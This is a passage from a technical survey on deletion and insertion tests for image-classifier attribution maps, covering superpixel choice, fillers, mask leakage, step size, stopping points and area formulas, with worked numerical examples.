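These figures depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They compared five replacement methods, from a constant colour to a diffusion model (a neural network that generates realistic image content), so a large spread is expected. They varied the number of superpixels from 10 to 500, and for the shapes they used squares, SLIC superpixels at two compactness settings, and SAM segments.

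The spread also describes only the height of the random baseline. A choice can move the baseline a little and still change which method ranks first. When Blücher and colleagues ranked attribution methods under 40 settings, the number of superpixels predicted the ranking at least as well as the replacement method did, despite its much smaller spread here. That experiment did not vary shape, so the 0.037 is weak evidence that shape is harmless.

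### Few large segments or many small ones

The best number of superpixels depends on the filler. Blücher and colleagues tested three simple fillers: the average colour of the data set, a colour sampled from the same image, and content from a random training image. All three gave higher reliability scores with a few large segments than with many small ones. The two inpainting methods showed the opposite trend.

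Edges explain much of the result for constant colours. Removing half the tiles of a 224×224 image at random adds about 900 pixels of new edge with a 5×5 grid and about 4,700 with a 22×22 grid. A classifier that has rarely seen images full of coloured blocks may respond to the blocks themselves. Training can reduce this problem. Of two ResNet50 classifiers, the one trained with heavier image augmentation still recognized the correct class under heavy masking with constant colours.

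Inpainting works better with small holes because more intact content is close by. A program can continue fur across a gap 10 pixels wide, but a gap 45 pixels wide, about the size of one segment when there are 25, may cover an entire eye, and the program then has to generate new content.

However, the higher score for inpainting with small segments can also mean that the inpainting restored what the evaluator tried to remove. The reliability score rises both when the model copes well with missing content and when hardly any content is missing. Perfect restoration would leave every deletion curve flat, and the test would measure nothing. The experiments stayed well short of that point, and MoRF curves separated the attribution methods better as the score rose.

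An evaluator therefore shouldn't copy the number of superpixels from a paper that used a different filler. Diffusion inpainting consistently scored highest for reliability among the five fillers, but even its score fell as the segments grew. A simple fill does better with a few large segments, but then, as with large tiles, the test doesn't measure how well a saliency map locates evidence within a segment.

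### What the outline of a hole reveals

To compare shapes fairly, Blücher and colleagues kept only images with about 75 segments under each algorithm. Compared with squares and SLIC, SAM segments raised the reliability score for all three simple fills and lowered it for both inpainting methods. Images with about 75 SAM segments are probably busier than average, so this result may not carry over to simple scenes.

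The explanation for the simple fills is that they preserve the segment's outline. If SAM outlines a dog exactly and the evaluator paints that segment grey, the fur and eyes disappear but the dog's silhouette remains. A grey square reveals much less about what it covers.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, describe this leakage with information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels the evaluator removed, and $x'$ the image after filling. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. Then

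$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side is all the information about the class that a classifier could learn from the damaged image. On the right, the first term is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third subtracts whatever part of that shape information the filled image hides. If the filler is a colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information leaked by the mask's shape.

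Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both answers are equally likely and an attribution method finds the object perfectly. After the evaluator blacks out the object, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits about the answer, but the position of the black area contains 1 bit. The total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. The test would rate a perfect explanation as worthless because accuracy would not fall.

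Their analysis covers pixel masks in a test that trains a new classifier on the damaged images, and this classifier can learn to use the shapes of the masks. In an ordinary deletion test the model stays fixed, so it can use a mask's outline only if it already responds to such outlines. Less information should therefore leak through the masks in a deletion test, though Blücher and colleagues connect the higher scores for SAM segments to the same effect.

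Leakage may also distort the curve of a good ordering more than that of a random one. A method that ranks all the dog's segments first produces a dog-shaped hole early in the curve. Random removal produces scattered pieces of dog and background, whose combined outline gives little indication of a dog. If the model responds to silhouettes, leakage makes the good method's curve fall too slowly but hardly changes the random baseline.

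Inpainting hides the outline better but has trouble with semantic segments for another reason. Removing a square usually leaves part of the object around the hole, such as an ear or a patch of fur, which the program can extend. When the whole head is missing, only grass surrounds the gap, and the program may fill it with more grass. Blücher and colleagues count the lower score as a loss of reliability, but for a deletion test the result may be closer to what the evaluator wanted, because the head is really gone.

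The one clear advantage of SAM segments was that the reliability score varied less between fillers than it did with any other shape. Blücher and colleagues still concluded that SAM is generally not worth the computation it requires, and that combining it with diffusion inpainting can do harm.

### Adding up or averaging within unequal segments

Superpixels differ in size, so the order of removal can depend on whether the evaluator sums or averages the pixel scores. SAM's segments differ enormously in size, since one may cover the whole sky and another a single eye. Suppose segment P has 400 pixels with a mean score of 0.01, and segment Q has 100 pixels with a mean of 0.03. P ranks higher by sum (4 versus 3), but Q ranks higher by mean.

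| Scoring rule | P | Q | Removed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sum | 4 | 3 | P |
| mean | 0.01 | 0.03 | Q |

If the pixel scores add up to the change in output, removing P has a larger effect than removing Q, but Q has three times the effect per pixel removed. Summed scores therefore suit a horizontal axis that counts segments, and mean scores suit one that counts pixels.

If every pixel score contains independent noise of typical size $\sigma$, the noise in the mean is $\sigma/20$ for P and $\sigma/10$ for Q, so averaging pushes small segments towards both ends of the order by chance. The noise in the sum is $20\sigma$ for P and $10\sigma$ for Q, so summing does the same to large segments. With unsigned scores, summing also systematically favours large segments, so a large area of sky can rank above an eye just because it contains more pixels.

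Blücher and colleagues average the pixel scores inside each superpixel, but their area formula weights every superpixel equally, regardless of size. Summing the pixel scores would fit that formula better for LRP, because LRP scores conserve the total output.

Averaging also makes maps more stable. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged gradients within SLIC or Quickshift segments and found that maps from two separately trained networks then resembled each other much more closely. They also proved that averaging never increases the distance between a network's gradient map and that of an ideally trained network. But the proof holds for any grouping, even a single segment covering the whole image, which can't show which regions matter. This kind of stability is therefore not evidence that the averaged map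 is more faithful.

### Testing explainers on their own segments

Some explainers, such as LIME and Shapley values with superpixels as features, produce one score per segment directly. XRAI (2019) segments the image at several scales, sums Integrated Gradients within each region, and builds its map from the regions with the most attribution per unit of area.

If the deletion test uses the same segments as the explainer, the explainer has already measured the effect of removing them. Its scores need no pooling because its segments match the removal units exactly. A pixel-level method has to predict those effects indirectly, and pooling then discards its finer detail. Occlusion had the same advantage on 8×8 tiles.

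*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a good order in which to add image regions. It divides each image into 64 regions with SLICO, a variant of SLIC that adjusts compactness automatically. The basic search repeatedly adds the region that most improves a score computed from the model's outputs on partial images, the same kind of output that insertion and deletion curves plot. On images that CLIP RN101 classified correctly, this search reached an insertion AUC of 0.668, against 0.450 for RISE and 0.339 for plain gradients.

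The search does find better orders of those 64 regions, but its lead over gradients combines the benefit of shared regions with that of optimising the test score directly, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. It is also unclear whether 64 regions is the right level of detail. Gu and colleagues also tried starting the search from about 16 coarse groups. Compared with a search that started with combinations of fine regions, this scored higher on CLIP RN101 (0.704 against 0.685) but lower on a standard ResNet-101 (0.839 against 0.848). The two searches differ in other ways too, so these small gaps are only weak evidence that the best grouping depends on the model.

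### How much of the Shapley lead comes from shared units

In their final benchmark, Blücher and colleagues used 25 superpixels and filled the removed ones by classical inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. Their score, which they call the symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the LeRF deletion curve minus the area under the MoRF curve, so random order scores 0 and higher is better.

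Besides Shapley values, the benchmark includes two segment-based methods that need less computation. PredDiff removes one segment from the intact image and records the change in output. ArchAttribute restores one segment to an otherwise filled image.

| Method | Scores produced for | Filler used by the method | Symmetric relevance gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | superpixels | classical inpainting | 0.47 |
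| Shapley values | superpixels | mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | pixels | none | 0.35 |
| PredDiff | superpixels | classical inpainting | 0.33 |
| ArchAttribute | superpixels | classical inpainting | 0.25 |
| Gradient saliency | pixels | none | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | pixels | zero reference image | 0.23 |

Blücher and colleagues conclude that explanations from occluding segments are significantly more faithful than pixel-level ones. The table supports this for Shapley values but not for segment-based methods as a group. PredDiff and ArchAttribute used the same 25 segments and the same filler as the test, yet both scored below LRP, so sharing the test's segments does not by itself guarantee a higher score.

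Shapley values computed with the same filler as the test beat LRP by 0.12. The lead fell to 0.05 when the filler was the mean colour instead, so more than half of it depended on the matching filler. The remaining 0.05 could come from better attribution, from shared segments, or from averaging LRP's scores over segments of unequal size, and the benchmark cannot separate these causes.

A second benchmark used diffusion inpainting in the test, which none of the Shapley versions had used, and measured only how far the MoRF curve ran below the random baseline. Shapley values scored 0.20 to 0.22 and LRP scored 0.21, so Shapley values no longer led, even though the segments were still shared. This tie is hard to reconcile with a large, constant bonus for shared segments, unless LRP was the better method on this benchmark and the bonus made up the difference.

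One could check this directly by computing Shapley values on one segmentation and running the deletion test on another with the same number of units, such as a 5×5 grid. Some loss would be unavoidable, because a grid tile may overlap several superpixels with different scores. Comparing that loss with the 0.05 gap would still show whether shared units could account for it.

The choice of 25 superpixels is also questionable. Blücher and colleagues kept the number low so that their Shapley estimates would converge, since even 25 segments have more than 33 million possible subsets. That is a sound reason, but it fits the segment size to the Shapley method, one of the methods being compared. Each segment covers about 2,000 pixels of a 224×224 image, and any differences LRP finds between pixels within a segment cannot improve its score.

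### Segmentation inside the explainer

Segmentation also affects an explainer when the test does not use segments. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the components of perturbation-based explainers into more than 300 versions. They compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 centres, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. They tested the explainers by removing pixels and measured the symmetric relevance gain, given here in percent.

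The researchers either gave every pixel in a segment the same explainer score or blended the scores smoothly across segment borders. The rows below differ in the formula that turns the model's outputs into scores. Prediction difference is the average drop when a segment is hidden, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Formula | Grid, uniform | SLIC, uniform | Grid, smoothed | SLIC, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
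| prediction difference | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

With uniform scores, replacing the grid with SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the choice of formula changed the score by at most 1.2 points. With smoothed scores, SLIC added only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as the choice of formula. A comparison between LIME and RISE as published may therefore reflect their default segments more than their formulas. The number of random masks had a much larger effect than either the segmentation or the formula. RISE's formula scored 16.0 with 50 masks and 25.6 with several thousand.

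The test removed pixels, so the SLIC explainers had no advantage from using the same units as the test. The result is therefore stronger evidence for SLIC than a better score in a test that removed SLIC segments would be.

Removing pixels rather than whole segments makes the gain from smoothing harder to interpret. Each step removed about 11% of the image, or 5.4 grid segments, so a step usually ended partway through a segment. When scores were uniform within a segment, about 1,000 pixels tied, and the software broke the ties arbitrarily. Smoothing gave those pixels an order, so some of its benefit may come from avoiding ties, which would matter less in a test that removes whole segments.

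If SLIC beats a grid, a more accurate algorithm might do better still, but which algorithm is more accurate can depend on the number of segments. Walther and colleagues compared 31 algorithms on photographs with human-drawn outlines and repeated the ranking over four ranges of superpixel counts, from 50–500 to 400–1,200. Rankings for regular shape and for overlap with objects were fairly stable. Rankings for how well segment borders follow object contours changed much more, and one algorithm, NNSC, moved between 8th and 27th place.

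SLIC ranked 14th to 16th on contours and 18th or 19th on overlap with objects, so better algorithms exist at every scale tested. SPAM, which uses a large pretrained segmentation model as a guide, ranked first or second on both. Walther and colleagues measured only segment quality and did not run a deletion test with the segments. Contours also leak through a simple fill, so the algorithm that traces objects best may give the model the clearest silhouettes.

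## Choosing how many units to remove per step

After choosing a removal unit, the evaluator has to decide how many units to remove between runs of the model. This choice usually depends on computing time. The table gives the number of runs for one 224×224 image and the total time for a modest comparison of seven methods on 1,000 images, assuming a computer that processes 1,000 images per second.

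| Step size | Runs per curve | Runs for the comparison | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel | 50,176 | 351 million | about 4 days |
| 224 pixels | 224 | 1.6 million | 26 minutes |
| 10% of the pixels | 10 | 70,000 | 70 seconds |

Adding an insertion test doubles the number of runs. Larger removal units need far fewer. The complete curve takes 196 runs for the patches of a ViT-B/16 and 25 for 25 superpixels, so step size matters most when the unit is a single pixel.

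### Step sizes in published tests

Quantus, a Python library of tests for explanations, removes one feature per step by default. The example in its documentation uses MNIST, where single-pixel removal takes only 784 runs per image. Keeping the default for ImageNet photographs takes 64 times as many runs.

Papers on photographs generally use larger steps. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) removed or restored 1% of the pixels at a time. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) used steps of 5%, or about 51 pixels, on 32×32 images and stopped at 45% because accuracy changed most at the start. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) used steps of 10%.

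Papers from 2026 don't use a standard step size either. Of the pixel tests on transformers described earlier, one used steps of 224 pixels and another used steps of 5% of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) measured the output at 128 evenly spaced levels up to 90% removed, so each step was about 0.7% of the image.

### How the step size affects the area

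If the removal order and replacement values are fixed, a larger step only skips some of the altered images. The insertion formula in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows this because its score is a weighted average of the model's outputs on partly restored images. The ranking alone determines those images, and the integration rule sets the weights. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) defines both curves one feature at a time, and larger steps sample from those complete curves.

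The straight-line rule given earlier for equal steps, known as the trapezoidal rule, also works for uneven ones. Let $f(t)$ be the output after removing a share $t$ of the units. For measurements at levels $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m = 1$, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} (t_j - t_{j-1})\,\frac{f(t_{j-1}) + f(t_j)}{2}.$$

The trapezoidal rule's error is large when the curve bends sharply between two measurements. Suppose method C's output starts at 1 and halves with every 2.3% of the image removed, while method D's halves with every 13.9%. Both curves lie below the straight lines joining their measurements, so the rule overstates the area under each.

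| Step size | Area for C (steep) | Area for D (gentle) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.203 |
| 5% | 0.039 | 0.200 |
| 1% | 0.034 | 0.199 |
| complete curve | 0.033 | 0.199 |

Steps of 10% overstate the area under C's curve by two thirds and the area under D's by 2%. C is the better method here, and the coarse step understates its lead. Coarse steps penalize methods that quickly find a small, decisive region.

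LeRF curves tend to have the opposite shape, staying high and then falling sharply. The straight lines run below such a curve, so the rule understates its area. A score that subtracts the MoRF area from the LeRF area, such as the symmetric relevance gain, comes out too small because the MoRF area is overstated and the LeRF area is understated.

If the output never rises during removal, there is a simple limit on the error. The true area must lie between the sum that uses the higher end of each interval and the sum that uses the lower end. The trapezoidal result is halfway between the two, so with equal steps of width $h$

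$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{h}{2}\,\bigl(f(0) - f(1)\bigr).$$

The next table applies this limit to a complete curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.

| Step size | Used by | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 224 pixels (0.45%) | *Sparse but Not Simpler* | 0.002 |
| about 0.7% | Trędowicz and colleagues | 0.003 |
| 1% | Cooper and colleagues | 0.005 |
| 5% | Nielsen and colleagues | 0.023 |
| 10% | Barkan and colleagues | 0.045 |

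Actual errors are usually much smaller than these limits, and they partly cancel when two methods have curves of similar shape. Still, published differences are often smaller than the limits too. In the ResNet101 comparison by Barkan and colleagues, eight of the ten rival methods had deletion scores between 0.135 and 0.146. With only ten measurements per curve, these scores are weak evidence for how the eight methods rank. Trędowicz and colleagues report a lead of about 0.06 over the closest rival on each of two transformers, which is far more than steps of 0.7% could produce.

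Another concern is that the method Barkan and colleagues propose generates several candidate maps for each image and keeps whichever scores best on the test. Scoring eight candidates at ten steps each takes 80 runs per image, compared with about 400,000 if the test removed single pixels. For the version that also adapts to each image, going from 4 to 64 candidates lowered the deletion score from 0.120 to 0.080. Some of that gain may come from maps whose outputs are low at the ten measured levels but higher in between. Measuring the winning maps at intermediate levels, such as 5%, 15% and 25%, would show how much.

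The limit doesn't hold if the output rises as pixels are removed. Trędowicz and colleagues found such rises for methods with signed scores when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the output rises and then falls between two measurements, the computed area doesn't reflect either change.

Averaging over many images reduces error only when the errors differ in sign. If the output for each image drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at some point, the area for one image can be off by up to 0.05 with 10% steps. When the drops fall at random positions within the steps, the typical error in an average over 1,000 images is only about 0.001. But if every drop comes within the first 2% of removal, every area is at least 0.03 too large, and so is the average, however many images it includes.

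### A ranking that reverses with the step size

The outputs below show how a change of step can swap two methods.

| Share removed | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **AUC, 25% steps** | **0.3375** | **0.3625** |
| **AUC, 50% steps** | **0.40** | **0.35** |

A lower deletion area is better, so A ranks first with 25% steps and B ranks first with 50% steps. The larger step skips the measurement at 25%, where A does best, and replaces A's output of 0.30 there with 0.65, the midpoint of a straight line from 1.00 to 0.30. B's output there changes only from 0.70 to 0.60.

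Halving the step again could also reverse the result at 25% steps. If A's output at 12.5% is still 0.90 and all the other new measurements lie on the straight lines between the existing points, A's area rises to 0.369 and B is ahead again.

Reversals of this kind require the two curves to cross. If A's output is below B's at every level, A has the smaller area whatever levels the evaluator measures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes an ideal case in which the ranking with the best area also picks the best subset of every size. This holds under a monotonicity assumption, which is weaker than assuming that features contribute additively. Practical attribution methods only approximate that ranking, so their curves can cross. Plotting the average curves is a quick way to see which pairs of methods could change order.

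### When the step size changes more than the sampling

Tied scores are one exception to this account. Cooper and colleagues' method scores large cells first and refines only the important ones. On a 224×224 image the first cells are 28 pixels wide, so all 784 pixels in an unrefined cell have the same score, but a 1% step removes only 502. A measurement taken partway through a cell depends on how the sorting routine breaks the tie.

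Smaller steps add more of these arbitrary measurements. When a 14×14 map from a vision transformer is copied to pixel level without interpolation, each score covers a block of 256 pixels. With steps of 224 pixels, only 28 of the 224 measurements come at the end of a block, while with steps of 256 pixels, all 196 do. Halving the step further would make the area under the curve converge, but to a value that partly depends on the sorting routine. Removing whole blocks avoids the problem, and averaging over several random orders of the tied pixels reduces it. Ties among the lowest-scored pixels matter little in a MoRF deletion test if the output is already near zero when they are removed, but they can matter in a LeRF test, which removes those pixels first.

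Random replacement values are another exception if the software draws new ones for each measurement. Quantus lists "random" and "uniform" among its replacement options, and Trędowicz and colleagues ran some of their tests with a filler that adds noise to values interpolated from neighbouring pixels. Two runs can then give different results even at the same removal level, so a change in the score after halving the step may just be noise.

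Finer steps reduce this noise because independent errors partly cancel. If the output at each level varies by about 0.05 between draws, the area varies by about 0.016 with 10 steps and 0.005 with 100. The evaluator can instead take all replacement values from a single noise image. Measurements at shared levels then agree exactly, but the score depends on that particular image, so the test is worth repeating with several.

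Some tests don't use an area at all. Nielsen and colleagues describe fidelity metrics, which correlate the attribution scores with the drops in output. If such a test removes units in batches, it compares the total score of each batch with the drop that the batch causes. Suppose an output of 0.60 falls to zero as four units go in turn:

| Unit | Attribution score | Drop in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
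| first | 5 | 0.10 |
| second | 4 | 0.30 |
| third | 3 | 0.00 |
| fourth | 2 | 0.20 |

With one unit per step, the correlation between scores and drops is 0. With two per step, the batches have total scores of 9 and 5 and drops of 0.40 and 0.20, so the correlation is 1. The deletion AUC for the same outputs changes only from 0.30 to 0.25. The correlation changes so much because changing the batch size changes what it measures. Smaller batches bring an area closer to its true value but don't do the same for the correlation, so the evaluator has to choose the batch size for a reason and report the size used.

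### What the ablation in *Learn to Rank* tested

*Learn to Rank* varied the number of steps used to train an explainer, a network that learns to produce attribution maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Complete curves for every training image would have required too much computation, so the researchers approximated each curve with 4, 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced steps. The trained explainer's insertion score improved up to 16 steps, with only marginal gains beyond that. Training with 8 steps took about 2 hours instead of 4.5 and reduced quality only slightly.

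The paper takes the plateau as a sign that 16 steps approximate the curve densely enough. That is reasonable for training, but it doesn't show that 16 steps are enough to compare finished methods. An explainer can learn a good ranking from inaccurate areas, as long as better maps usually get better scores. Training also used square regions of varying size and position, which spreads the sampling errors over many different removals. An evaluation has to separate closer scores, such as the explainer's deletion score of 0.138 and its closest rival's 0.142 in the paper's main comparison, on ViT-B/16. With 16 equal steps, the area under a curve that falls from 0.9 to 0 can be off by up to 0.028. The experiment did not score the same finished maps with both 16 steps and more.

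### Finding a suitable step size

An evaluator can find a suitable step by halving it until the results stop changing:

1. Fix the order of tied units and the replacement values. Choose a few hundred images and compute the area for every method with a coarse step, such as 10%.
2. Halve the step and compute the areas again. The new levels include all the old ones, so going from 10 to 20 to 40 steps takes 40 runs per curve in total.
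3. Compare the change in each score with the gaps between methods. For a smooth curve, each halving cuts the error to about a quarter, so the remaining error is about a third of the last change. For method D above, halving the step from 10% to 5% lowered the area by 0.003 and left an error of 0.001.
4. Stop when the scores no longer change at the precision of the published table and the ranking has stayed the same through two halvings in a row. One is not enough, as methods A and B show.

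If only a few runs are possible, it helps to put more of them where the curve is steep. *Learn to Rank* notes that good deletion and insertion scores depend on a steep change early on. Ten runs at 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 25, 40, 60, 80 and 100% removed give an area of 0.036 for the steep curve C, compared with 0.055 for ten equal steps and a true value of 0.033. The estimate for the gentle curve D stays at 0.203. With uneven levels, the evaluator has to weight each interval by its width, as the trapezoidal formula does, because a plain average of the outputs would give the early part too much weight. For a LeRF curve, the extra levels belong near the end. All methods and the random baseline need to use the same levels.

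The evaluator also has to divide the available runs between steps and images. With 100,000 runs per method, one could test 10,000 images at 10 levels or 1,000 images at 100 levels. Scores for Trędowicz and colleagues' method varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the average has a standard error of about 0.005 over 1,000 images and 0.001 over 10,000. But ten equal steps can add a systematic error of up to 0.045 to a curve that falls from 0.9 to 0, while 100 steps keep it below 0.005. Testing 1,000 images at 100 levels is therefore safer, unless a trial on a small sample shows that ten levels are enough.

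## Choosing the stopping point, the axes and the area formula

In the four-quarter example, the model's outputs were 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Published formulas turn these five numbers into scores from 0.20 to 1.70. Many of the differences are harmless because they affect every method equally, but some change which method scores best.

### Where to stop removing

Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% of the image because they were interested only in the highly relevant regions, not in how a map orders the rest. Gevaert and colleagues kept a limit of 15% because each removal makes the image less like the training data, so later outputs are less informative about the original prediction. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prefer to continue until every feature has changed.

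The choice can decide the winner. Suppose methods E and F give these outputs:

| Share removed | Method E | Method F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With straight lines between the points, the area up to 20% is 0.1225 for E and 0.125 for F, so E is slightly ahead. Over the complete curve, the area is 0.3025 for E and 0.245 for F, so F is clearly ahead. The ranking reverses at about 22% removed.

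E is better at finding the single most decisive region, and F is better at finding all the evidence. If a dog fills 40% of a photograph, a test that stops after removing 15% of the pixels can't penalize a method for ranking half the dog below the grass. Removing the whole image does penalize it, but much of the score then comes from heavily damaged images. Stopping early reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because removing scattered single pixels can disturb a model from the first step.

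Complete removal also makes differences look smaller. If two curves differ by 0.10 on average over the first 15% and coincide afterwards, their areas over the full range differ by only 0.015. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, suspect that this happens with long texts, where most removals have no effect and dilute the average.

A 15% limit makes less sense when the least relevant units go first, because the test then removes only the lowest-scored pixels and a mediocre map may pass as easily as a good one. Trędowicz and colleagues ran their LeRF curves to 90%. They also recorded the output probability with only the top 10% of pixels kept. Raising the number of optimisation steps in their method from 50 to 100 improved the area from 64.9% to 66.5%, but raising it from 50 to 500 lowered the probability from 79.6% to 73.1%. They attribute this to longer optimisation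 producing a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. The two tests also used different fillers, so the stopping point may not explain the whole difference.

The safest approach is to run the complete curve and report the area at several cut-offs. The additional cut-offs require no extra model runs, since the complete curve contains all the shorter ones. Samek and colleagues did something similar by plotting AOPC against the number of removals, up to their limit of 100.

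In the pseudocode for *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero until no non-zero pixels remain, then spread the steps taken over an axis from 0 to 1. Suppose the software works on raw pixel values and a black border covers 20% of the image. If a map ranks the border last, the run stops after 80% of the pixels. If the output is near zero by then, stretching the axis makes the area about 25% larger than it would be for a full-length run. A map that wrongly ranks the border first gets a full-length run and so avoids this penalty. Using the same number of steps for every method prevents the problem.

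### Left, right and trapezoidal sums

A left sum multiplies the width of each interval by the output at its start, and a right sum uses the output at its end. The trapezoidal rule averages the two. If all steps have the same width $h$ and removal stops at level $t_m$, then

$$\text{left sum} - \text{right sum} = h\,\bigl(f(0) - f(t_m)\bigr).$$

Every method starts from the same intact image and, if removal runs to completion with a fixed filler, ends with the same blank one. The sums from different area rules then differ by the same amount for every method, so the ranking doesn't depend on the rule. Hama and colleagues point out that an evaluator can leave out the first output, the last output or both without changing the difference between two removal orders.

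Early stopping breaks this guarantee because the last outputs differ. For E and F at 20% removed, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Method E | Method F | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left sum | 0.150 | 0.160 | E |
| trapezoidal | 0.1225 | 0.125 | E |
| right sum | 0.095 | 0.090 | F |

Switching from the left sum to the right sum changes the gap between two methods by the step width times the difference in their last outputs. Here that is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which is more than E's lead of 0.010 under the left sum. With steps of 1% and the same last outputs, the change would be 0.0015. The choice of sum therefore matters most for short curves with few measurements.

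Uneven steps also break the guarantee, even with complete removal, because the difference between the sums then depends on where each curve drops. An evaluator who measures more often at the steep end should use the trapezoidal rule, which has the smaller error.

The next table applies published formulas to the four-quarter example. Blücher and colleagues sum all $n+1$ outputs but divide by $n$, so with 25 superpixels a constant output of 1 would score 1.04. Samek and colleagues include the intact image, which has a drop of zero, in their AOPC, while Edin and colleagues leave it out.

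| Formula | Score |
| --- | --- |
| average without the intact image (Gevaert and colleagues) | 0.20 |
| trapezoidal area | 0.30 |
| average of all five outputs | 0.34 |
| average without the blank image | 0.40 |
| sum of all five, divided by four (Blücher and colleagues) | 0.425 |
| AOPC, divided by five (Samek and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| AOPC, divided by four (Edin and colleagues) | 0.70 |
| sum of all five (Hama and colleagues) | 1.70 |

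If removal is complete and proceeds in equal steps, all eight formulas rank methods identically, provided that a high AOPC is treated as good and a high area as bad. But scores from different papers can be compared only if they were computed with the same formula.

### Counting segments or counting pixels

Superpixels differ in size, so an evaluator can space the measurements by the number of segments removed or by the share of pixels removed. In the earlier pooling example, ranking by summed scores removed segment P (400 pixels) first, while ranking by mean scores removed segment Q (100 pixels) first. If a segment R with 500 pixels makes up the rest of the image, P, Q and R cover 40%, 10% and 50% of it.

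| Order | Output after each removal | Area by segment count | Area by share of pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, Q, R | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.367 | 0.36 |
| Q, P, R | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.433 | 0.29 |

The intact image has an output of 1 in both cases. The choice of axis changes which removal order scores better, although the model's outputs stay the same. Removing P first scores better when the axis counts segments, because it causes the larger drop. When the axis measures the share of pixels removed, removing Q first scores better because it lowers the output by 0.4 while removing only 10% of the image.

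The axis should match the pooling rule, and the random baseline has to use the same axis as the methods. Counting pixels makes the result easier to compare with a pixel-level test, but it also makes the steps uneven, and their positions differ from image to image. The evaluator can still average the areas directly, but has to interpolate the curves to common levels before averaging them.

If the axis counts steps without dividing by their total number, the area grows with the number of steps. Hama and colleagues use such an axis, from 0 to $n$, for their theory. An area of 0.30 on an axis from 0 to 1 becomes 1.2 with four quarters, 58.8 with 196 patches and about 15,000 with single pixels. This doesn't affect the ranking on a single image. But if the number of segments varies between images, an image with 300 segments gets ten times the weight of one with 30 in the average.

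The sample output on the *Evaluation* page of ReX, a tool for explaining image classifiers, lists an insertion score of 1.07. The area under a curve of probabilities can't exceed 1 when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so this score must involve some other scaling, such as dividing by the output for the intact image.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains Earth-system models with about 4.8 million input entries, uses a logarithmic axis. The first 1% of the entries takes up 70% of the axis, and the last 90% takes up 15%. This works like gradual early stopping. The logarithmic axis suits an input in which a few entries matter, but it hardly tests how a method orders the rest.

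Even with a normalised axis, very different curves can have the same area. Hama and colleagues interpret a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model no longer recognises the bird at all. That would be exact if the output stayed at 1 until 27% of the pixels were removed and then dropped to 0. But a straight decline from 1 to 0 over the first 54% has the same area.

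### Probability, logit or accuracy

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Gevaert and colleagues plot logits, while Trędowicz and colleagues plot the probability of the target class. Other tests plot accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly.

The scale can change the ranking even though a higher logit always means a higher probability when the other logits stay fixed. The next example has two classes, and the logit of the other class stays at 0.

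| Share removed | G, probability | H, probability | G, logit | H, logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| one third | 0.90 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| two thirds | 0.02 | 0.30 | −3.89 | −0.85 |
| all | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.60 |
| **AUC** | **0.473** | **0.450** | **−0.56** | **−0.22** |

Method H scores better than method G on probability but worse on logits. They tie on accuracy because the model is correct after one third and wrong after two thirds under both methods. The logit scale magnifies changes near 0 and 1, so G scores much better for reaching 0.02 instead of 0.30.

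Hama and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, the same feature order gives the best area on both scales. Even then, which of two imperfect orders has the better area can depend on the scale.

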